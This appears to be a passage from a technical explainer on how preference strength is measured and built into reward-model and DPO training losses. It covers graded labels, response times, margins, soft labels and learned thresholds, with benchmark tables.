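The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 directly tests a related ability, using questions with several correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores answers to "Name a colour of the rainbow" and gives 3.0 to "red", 1.2 to "green" and 1.0 to "brown". It passes the first part of the test because both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but it fails the second because the gap between the correct answers (1.8) is much larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.2). In reinforcement learning, such a model would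 push the policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

These are some of the scores that Malik and colleagues published in June 2025:

| Model | Average over all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B (LLM judge) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 81.1 |
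| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 75.4 | 67.2 |

LLM judges appear at both ends of the table, so using a judge instead of a trained reward model does not guarantee a good score. The three Skywork models belong to the same series but differ by up to 14 points on Ties. The smallest scored 96.6 on the subset that tests for off-topic answers, close to the best model's 98.4. A model can be very good at finding the better response and still score equally good responses differently.

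Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. Performance on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the overall benchmark average, but a lower correlation with the Ties score. They explain that none of the tasks requires the skill that Ties measures. Best-of-N sampling needs to pick only one correct answer, so it doesn't matter whether the other correct answers have similar scores. This matters more in reinforcement learning, where arbitrary differences between the scores of correct answers can make the policy's responses less diverse.

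## How can preference strength be measured?

Ties indicate which score differences should be close to zero, but not how large the other differences should be. Their size matters because a language model samples its responses, and reinforcement learning optimizes the average reward over those samples. Suppose one policy gives a good answer 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time, while another always gives a mediocre answer. If the scores are 3 for good, 2 for mediocre and 0 for harmful, the first policy has the higher average reward, 2.7 against 2. If the harmful answer scores −10 instead, the ranking of the three answers stays the same, but the first policy's average falls to 1.7, below the second's.

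### Trade-offs between prompts

Preference strength also matters when training improves a model on one prompt and makes it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can always find the most preferred model from ordinal labels, which record only which response is better. In their proof, model 1 answers the first of two prompts better and model 2 answers the second better. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their labels are identical, so any method that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the model they prefer less.

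Such trade-offs are common. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt never changes which model is best, but doubling only one prompt's scores can. A developer therefore needs reward differences to be on a common scale across prompts.

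The theorem assumes that labels always follow the true preference. If raters make more mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model implies, choice frequencies contain information about how far apart the two options are. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequencies don't measure importance (the typo problem from earlier) and that most pairs have only one label.

Binary labels can still provide some information about distances. In simulations in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a Bradley-Terry model was trained on error-free binary labels, and its score distances had a correlation of 0.53 with the true ones. But the simulations compared items drawn at random from a single pool, whereas preference data compare responses only within a prompt, which makes a common scale harder to learn.

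### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater, $5 represents five times the value of $1, whereas a rating of 5 need not be five times as good as a rating of 1. They collected hypothetical amounts from five labellers for more than 25,000 pairs. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation puts the labellers on a similar scale. The labellers said that giving an amount made each pair take roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice.

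Whitfill and Slocum then trained DPO's implicit reward difference to match the stated amount, a method they call CDPO. Their most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could also judge which model was better overall. CDPO picked the right model in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. The methods picked different models in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Both count as right if the labeller found the models equally good. Stated amounts therefore contain information about a person's own trade-offs, but the test doesn't show whether one person's amounts are comparable with another's.

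The results for full language models are less direct. On held-out pairs, CDPO and DPO produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair counted in proportion to its stated amount, CDPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. On stylistic differences, CDPO did worse than DPO, with 55.6% against 66.7%. We would expect this from a method that gives up small improvements to secure large ones. On Arena-Hard, which compares responses with GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO 3.8%.

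In another check, CDPO's reward differences had a 56% smaller squared error than DPO's when compared with held-out amounts. This result is less convincing because CDPO is trained to minimize that error, while DPO's rewards need not be in the same units as the amounts.

### Grades such as "slightly better"

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) regards exact values as hard for people to report and uses grades instead. It treats a "strong" preference as a statement that the utility difference exceeds a threshold. Many preference datasets already contain labels of this kind, but their scales differ:

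- Raters for *HelpSteer2* (2024) score each response from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness. The strength of a preference is then the difference between two scores.
- Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compare two responses directly and call one slightly better, better or much better.
- Raters for MultiPref call one response slightly or clearly better, or declare a tie. Each pair has four annotations, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

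Researchers usually measure agreement on these labels with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' labels) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

| Dataset | Label | κ |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one response, before quality control | 0.465 |
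| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of one response, after quality control | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2 | Preference, from the difference in overall scores | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded preference | Above 0.8 in every subset |
| MultiPref | Graded preference | 0.268 |

Quality control accounts for some of this range. HelpSteer2 removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three annotations that agreed most out of up to five. That selection would raise κ even if everyone rated at random. The two lowest figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which focused on disagreement between raters.

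κ can also be high when raters agree on strength no more than chance would predict. Suppose the grades run from 1 to 3, with a minus sign when the second response is better. Two raters always agree on which response is better, and each response is better half the time, but each rater picks the grade at random. Their labels have an average squared difference of 4/3, compared with 28/3 expected by chance, so κ = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. The values above 0.8 for HelpSteer3-Preference could therefore come entirely from agreement on direction.

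The same grade may also mean different things to different teams. Scale AI annotated the general, science and coding subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference. Another company, Translated, annotated the multilingual subset, and its annotators chose "slightly better" more often. The developers suspect that the companies train annotators differently, but the multilingual responses may also have been closer in quality.

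### How long a decision takes

Response time requires no extra question. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and psychologists usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts towards one response at a rate v, with random fluctuations along the way. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches a boundary b and B when it reaches −b. This gives

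P(A preferred) = σ(2bv)

average decision time = (b/v) · tanh(bv), or b² when v = 0

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of 2bv. A cautious rater has a higher boundary, and therefore decides more slowly and more consistently. With b = 1, the formulas give:

| Drift v | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
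| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling v from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but halves the decision time, so response time is most useful for strong preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this in an estimator in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. They count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. Under the formulas above, this ratio equals v/b. They combine the ratios from different pairs with a linear regression on the options' features. Their bounds imply that an estimate from choices alone needs about seven times as many judgments for the same precision at v = 2 and b = 1, but that response times offer no such advantage at v = 0.

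Li and colleagues tested the estimator on a bandit problem, in which a system asks a person to choose between pairs of options until time runs out and must then identify their favourite. They simulated the questioning using models fitted to individual participants in three existing datasets. Adding response times reduced errors on all three. However, the setup assumes answers follow the drift-diffusion model, and the estimator averages repeated judgments of the same pair, which preference datasets rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the approach to neural reward models, using a loss designed so that small errors in the response-time model don't bias the reward.

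Pooling raters with different tastes can also make the estimate favour the option with the lower average drift. Suppose that b = 1 for everyone, 60% of raters prefer A with a drift of 1, and 40% prefer B with a drift of 2. The average drift favours B by 0.2, yet A wins 54% of the votes. Votes for B are faster (0.53 on average, against 0.76 for A), but the pooled ratio of choice to time still favours A.

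*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting each response time to a weight, then multiplying it by +1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. The expected value of the result equals that rater's drift, so averaging over all the judgments recovers the average drift, even if each rater makes only one judgment. The weights depend on b, which the method estimates from how rare very fast responses are.

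A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The estimated direction of the average preference had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target. Bradley-Terry, the simpler model, already reached 0.993–0.994, which left little room for improvement. A related paper, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), reports that binary labels alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new rater from examples in its prompt, but that adding response times can make this possible.

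Echenique and colleagues argue that response times measure how intense a preference is, which would make it possible to add up utilities across people. This assumes that drift equals the utility difference. But a fast decision, like a consistent one, may only show that the comparison was easy, as in the typo example. The theory also assumes that all raters share the same boundary. Otherwise, a cautious rater can look like one with weak preferences. Response times are also harder to interpret for language data, because long texts take time to read and crowdworkers may be distracted.

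### What a split vote means

Developers can also infer strength from the number of annotators who choose each response. A 3-to-1 vote suggests a weaker preference than a unanimous vote, but it has at least two possible explanations. All four annotators may weakly prefer A, each choosing it 75% of the time, or three-quarters of the annotator pool may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. Both cases produce a 3-to-1 vote for A 42% of the time, so developers cannot tell them apart from the vote counts.

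Asking the same people again would help distinguish weak preferences from firm ones. Annotators with the shared weak preference would repeat their own choice only 62.5% of the time, while those with firm preferences would almost always repeat it. Asking raters to grade the strength of their preference also helps. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after leaving out pairs where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Many split votes therefore involve at least one rater with a clear preference. A small reward difference can still be a reasonable compromise for such a pair, but it doesn't mean people are indifferent.

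### Comparing two comparisons

Some researchers have estimated strength from reward models instead of collecting it. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* (2024), for example, averaged the reward difference over an ensemble of reward models. An ensemble trained on binary labels adds no new judgments about strength, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem still applies.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels that compare two preferences. Given that A is better than B and C is better than D, the annotator says which preference is stronger. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so these labels address the lack of a common scale. Annotators also don't have to decide what "slightly better" means.

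Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's reward difference as a margin for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(d_strong − d_weak)

Training treats d_weak as a constant because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. For stability, the method also limits d_weak to a fixed range and calculates it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and took the labels from differences between UltraFeedback scores. With randomly chosen comparisons, DPO-PoP beat ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. A version of DPO that used the score differences as margins won 61.3% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Knowing which score differences were larger was therefore about as useful as knowing their exact values.

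GPT-4.1 then labelled comparisons among 5,000 preferences, and its labels agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback score differences 75% of the time. DPO-PoP had a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for score margins. DPO-PoP and ordinary DPO had the same accuracy on held-out preferences, about 63%.

Another version of DPO-PoP compared every preference with the same number of weaker ones and raised accuracy from 71% to 80%. However, accuracy was just as high with random strength labels, so the gain probably came from how the method chose the comparisons. None of these experiments used strength labels from people. A person would have to read two prompts and four responses for each label, and might find it hard to compare an improvement to a poem with a bug fix.

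### Ranking one annotator's comparisons

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, can use any of these signals without assuming that they mean the same thing for everyone. It first puts comparisons into groups where the signal should be consistent, such as those by one annotator. It then ranks each group from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest response to the slowest. It uses only the order, so it doesn't matter if one annotator always takes twice as long as another.

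Each ranking ends with an anchor, an imaginary comparison whose reward difference is fixed at zero. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, gives the probability of the whole order. For two comparisons with reward differences d₁ (stronger) and d₂ (weaker), it is

P(ranking) = e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) · e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. It makes training push both differences above zero, so the preferred response in each pair gets the higher reward. With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, the loss is 0.72. If the model swaps the two values, the loss rises to 1.53, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in either case. For a group with only one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can mix data with and without strength signals.

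Accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned the distances between items' utilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the absolute difference in their true utilities with the absolute difference in their predicted scores. Rescaling the scores does not change the correlation. A value of 1 means that the distances are right up to scale, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about them. Calculating it exactly requires the true utilities, which are normally available only in simulations.

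Their simulations used five groups of comparisons with different response speeds and at most 50 training comparisons in total. These are the results with all 50:

| Simulated data | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Noisy choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
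| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final results with 61–83% of the data. The method had to rank response times within separate groups. When it ranked those from all groups together, the distance correlation fell to 0.33–0.42, which was worse than not using response times.

The tests on human data used MultiPref and a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is an average over 30 training runs:

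| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |

Agreement gave a clear gain of 3.0 points, mainly in safety, maths and the Ties subset. But the agreement score also includes stated strength, because a clear preference counts as a full vote and a slight one as half a vote. For example, three clear votes for A and one slight vote for B score (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625, which is higher than the 0.5 for four slight votes for A.

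Measuring agreement also requires more labels. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on one annotation per pair, while the agreement score used all four. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs but used 2.8 times as many annotations. However, the extra information does not explain the whole gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the Bradley-Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities, its score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

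The 0.6-point gain from stated strength was not significant either. MultiPref has only two grades of strength, and slight preferences are more common, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength for ranking. A scale with more grades might work better.

Response time did no better than a random ranking. MultiPref recorded the total time spent on each pair, which included grading several qualities and writing justifications. For a typical annotator, this time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. The experiment is therefore a poor test of response time in a task where raters only choose.

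## How should preference strength enter the training loss?

To train on graded labels such as "slightly better", developers have either adjusted the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), by hand or replaced the model behind it.

### Adjusting the Bradley-Terry loss

Meta's report on its 2023 chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), subtracts a margin m from the reward difference:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

As before, d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". If raters score each response separately, m can be the difference between the two ratings. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

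Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the grade instead:

loss = −m · log σ(d)

Setting m = 3 for "much better" has the same effect as entering the pair in the dataset three times, so the scaled loss works like a vote weighted by preference strength. Suppose 60 raters find A slightly better and 40 find B much better. With the ordinary loss, the best-fitting reward difference is log(60/40) = 0.41 in favour of A. The scaled loss counts 60 votes for A and 120 for B, so the difference becomes log(120/60) = 0.69 in favour of B.

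A third option turns the grade into a soft label, a probability p that the chosen response is really the better one:

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when the reward difference d equals log(p/(1 − p)). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four grades, which correspond to reward differences of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

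All three losses also work in DPO, with the implicit reward difference as d. A margin in DPO is often called an offset, as in ODPO (DPO with an offset). The smaller β is, the further the language model must move from the reference policy to reach a given offset. At β = 0.1, d reaches 3 only when the log-odds between the two responses differ by 30 from their value under the reference policy.

### Thresholds for every grade

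The alternative is to model how raters choose a grade. Suppose that a rater's impression of the difference is d plus logistic noise, and that the grade depends on which thresholds this impression exceeds. With thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, the probabilities are

P(A significantly better) = σ(d − ζ₃)

P(A better) = σ(d − ζ₂) − σ(d − ζ₃)

P(A slightly better) = σ(d − ζ₁) − σ(d − ζ₂)

P(tie) = σ(d + ζ₁) − σ(d − ζ₁)

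The grades in favour of B are the mirror image. Statisticians call this an ordered logit model, and its loss is the negative log probability of the grade the rater reported. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds and rewards together from the data.

If the only labels are "A", "tie" and "B", only ζ₁ remains. A then wins with probability σ(d − ζ₁) and B with probability σ(−d − ζ₁), which is the Rao-Kupper model with α = ζ₁. Ties and grades are therefore intervals on the same line, so a dataset can contain both. Agresti had already fitted models of this kind to the seven-point typewriter ribbon labels in 1992, before Afsharrad and colleagues called their framework the first principled one for training reward models on graded preferences.

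For the top grade, the loss is −log σ(d − ζ₃), which is a margin loss with a learned margin. A lower grade has thresholds both above and below it, and its loss is lowest when d is halfway between them.

### Five losses on one pair

Suppose the current reward difference is d = 1 and the rater called the chosen response "significantly better". The table shows how strongly each loss pushes d upwards (the negative of its gradient). The margins and weights are 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", the corresponding soft labels are 0.95 and 0.75, and the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3. A DPO offset has the same values as the margin.

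| Loss | "Significantly better", d = 1 | "Slightly better", d = 1 | "Slightly better", d = 3 | Best d for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.05 | No limit |
| Margin or DPO offset | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | No limit |
| Scaled | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.05 | No limit |
| Soft label | 0.22 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 1.1 |
| Ordered thresholds | 0.88 | 0.23 | −0.61 | 1.5 |

For the "significantly better" pair, the margin and scaled losses have gradients of almost equal size at d = 1. If the model has the pair badly wrong, at d = −3, the gradient size is 2.86 for the scaled loss and 1.00 for the margin loss. If the model already has it right, at d = 3, the sizes are 0.14 and 0.50. Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss partly because they worry that a margin's high loss on pairs the model already ranks correctly could pull the model away from those correct predictions.

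Neither of these losses can teach a model that a difference is small, because they always push d in the same direction, only less strongly on a "slightly better" pair. Soft labels and thresholds pull d back down when it is too large for the grade. This would help in the earlier example of the misspelled word, where ordinary training produces a reward difference of 4.6. If 99 raters in 100 call the clean copy "slightly better" and the other calls the misspelled copy "slightly better", soft labels of 0.75 and 0.25 give a difference of about 1.1.

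### Llama 2's margin and its removal

Meta's raters graded more than a million comparisons on the four-point scale. The researchers trained reward models for helpfulness with two sets of margins and with none, and measured accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Margins, from top grade to bottom | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
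| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain is largest on the pairs that Meta considered most important, those where raters reported the strongest preferences, but it is still small. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 batches, so the standard error of an average is at least 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison between them more precise.

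The margins also split the rewards into a high group and a low group, more sharply when the margins were larger. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

A short calculation shows how this split can arise. Suppose all labels on one kind of pair say "significantly better", but 55% favour A and 45% favour B. The ordinary and scaled losses are both lowest at d = 0.2. With a margin of 3 on every label, the loss is lowest where 0.55 · σ(3 − d) = 0.45 · σ(3 + d), at d = 1.55. If 73% favour A instead, the margin increases the difference from 1 to 3.5. The margin therefore stretches small differences proportionally more than large ones. Meta rescaled rewards to a standard range before reinforcement learning, which removes a uniform stretch but not an uneven one like this.

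A year later, Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the data grew. With more data, a reward model can learn more about strength from how often raters choose each kind of response. Another possible reason is that the graded pairs changed. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better" or "unsure" labels rose sharply as the chat models improved, and the margin is zero for these pairs.

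A margin can also help when it carries no information about preference strength. As shown earlier, *TODO*, which used the same margin on every pair, beat ordinary DPO when trained without ties. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compared a constant margin with margins based on GPT-4's scores for each pair, and found little difference in how well the models reranked answers. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports benefits from margins that depend on the reward model's own confidence, without any human grades.

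### Weights instead of margins

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same human labels. Three to five annotators rated one response in each pair as slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. They dropped pairs with widely spread judgments and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 6,766 pairs for training.

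They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss, once from scratch and once starting from a model that had learned to predict helpfulness ratings. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Starting point | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model (93.0 before this step) | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Only the scaled loss improved on the helpfulness model. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any constant factor in the loss, so the gain probably comes from the weight of strong preferences relative to slight ones rather than from larger updates overall.

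That weight reflects agreement as well as strength. A pair gets the top grade only if its three judgments average at least 2.5, which requires near-unanimity. Kaufmann and colleagues found agreement a more useful signal than stated strength, so part of the benefit may come from giving more weight to reliable labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss is more robust because annotators make fewer mistakes on strong preferences.

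The way they chose the reported models makes the differences less certain. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best score. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point even without this selection. The gain was also uneven. In training from scratch, the scaled loss raised accuracy on the harder chat pairs from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%.

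In DPO, the choice of loss made almost no difference:

| DPO loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best of the three, but the AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 and the Arena-Hard confidence intervals are almost ±3 points. The margin and scaled versions did best with β = 0.001. At that value d stays close to zero, so margins of 1, 2 and 3 give gradient weights of roughly 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The margin therefore hardly distinguishes the grades, whereas the scaled loss still weights them 1:2:3.

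Nvidia continued to use the scaled loss for the reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, citing this comparison.

### Do finer grades help?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical argument for soft labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They call it the "wisdom of the crowd", after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. They assume that labels are right on average, so if 80% of people would prefer A to B, the average label for that pair should be 0.8, whatever scale the raters use.

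If the average label for a comparison is 0.8, a binary scale produces a label of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 0.16. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the average is the same if raters report 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that the finer scale also lowers the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise. With unlimited data, both scales lead to the same reward model.

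In this argument, strength means the share of people who prefer a response. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Annotators who followed this instruction would not call the response with the corrected typo "slightly better", because nearly everyone prefers the clean copy. Soft labels would then reproduce the large reward difference from ordinary training. The loss can therefore represent either how many people prefer a response or how much the difference matters, depending on the instructions.

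To test the theory, the researchers used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to calculate a preference probability for each pair, then generated labels on different scales from it. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
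| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit came from adding a single middle level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were at most half a point. All the grades were simulated, and the simulation was built so that the paper's assumption held. The finer labels also passed on more information from the larger model, which ranked first on RewardBench at the time. The experiment shows that less noisy labels help, but it doesn't show that finer grades from people are less noisy.

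In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent trend between 0% and 75% ties and fell to chance or below when every pair was a tie. Liu and colleagues also object that extending the Rao-Kupper model to five levels would require developers to tune several thresholds. Learning the thresholds by gradient descent avoids most of that tuning.

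### An ordinal scale for each response

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* applies the ordinal scale to single responses, rating each from 1 to 9, so preference strength can enter the loss through each response's absolute quality. "Bad" responses should score 1–3, "normal" ones 4–6 and "good" ones 7–9. A good and a bad response should therefore be at least four points apart, while two good ones may differ by only one point. With strict ranges, the model had no incentive to move scores further apart within a range, so the final method relaxes the boundaries.

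The paper's main results compare models built on different language models, but one experiment holds the base model fixed. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge role-playing responses, first on role-play data alone and then with general preference data added:

| Method | Role-play data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
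| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

A simple margin captured nearly all the benefit of the ordinal ratings. The quality labels added another one to two points, but the Bradley-Terry models did not have those labels.

### Learning the thresholds

In the broadest comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using margin, scaled and soft-label losses and three versions of the threshold model. The symmetric version uses the probabilities given earlier. The asymmetric version learns separate thresholds for each direction of preference. The all-threshold version sums a penalty for each threshold that d should be above or below.

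The formula printed for the all-threshold version assigns ties and slight preferences for the first response to the same interval, but it assigns slight preferences for the second response to a separate one. If the code follows this formula, the all-threshold version is at a disadvantage.

When thresholds and rewards are learned together, training can lower the loss just by scaling both up. For example, if a "slightly better" pair has d = 1.5, halfway between thresholds at 1 and 2, the model gives the correct grade a probability of 0.24, for a loss of 1.41. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by 4 raises the probability to 0.76 and lowers the loss to 0.27, although the model has learned nothing new. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up further always lowers the loss, so no finite set of rewards and thresholds minimizes it.

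Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has the same weakness when a model can rank every training pair correctly. The remedy here is a penalty on large thresholds:

total loss = Σ −log P(reported grade) + λ · Σ ζ²

Without the penalty, thresholds and rewards kept growing during training. With λ at 0.1 or 1, both stabilized, and rewards were slightly smaller at 1. The size of d therefore depends on both the raters' labels and λ, which the researchers tuned.

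### How often do learned thresholds win?

The table compares the symmetric version with the best of the three hand-adjusted losses in each setting. The numbers are average scores, in percent.

| Base model and dataset | RewardBench, thresholds | RewardBench, best alternative | RM-Bench, thresholds | RM-Bench, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
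| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

Symmetric thresholds score highest of the six methods in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. Afsharrad and colleagues describe an average advantage of 2–5% over all the alternatives. Averaged over the six settings, symmetric thresholds beat the strongest alternative by 1.8 points on RewardBench (the scaled loss) and 1.0 on RM-Bench (the margin). These comparisons omit the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so they can't show how much any method gains from the grades.

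Each result comes from a single training run, and another experiment in the paper suggests how much runs can vary. The researchers moved a share of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one level at random and retrained Llama. The RewardBench average was 84.3 with the original grades, 80.8 with 75% of them moved and 84.6 with all of them moved. Corrupting more grades should not raise the average by almost four points, so differences of that size between two losses may be due to chance.

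Afsharrad and colleagues conclude from this experiment that learned thresholds absorb annotators' systematic errors, but the grades moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors weren't systematic. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. It seems more likely that accuracy on these benchmarks depends mainly on which response raters preferred and very little on the exact grade. Replacing half of the labels with random ones, which does reverse some preferences, lowered the average to 75.7.

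### Can the model predict the grade?

Accuracy is a poor test of strength, so the paper also measures how often the threshold model predicts the rater's exact grade. The text reports about 55% exact matches and 85% within one level, for Llama on HelpSteer3 validation data. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the same method reached only 29.7% and 72.5%:

| Method, HelpSteer2 test set | Exact grade | Within one level |
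|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Thresholds learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% |

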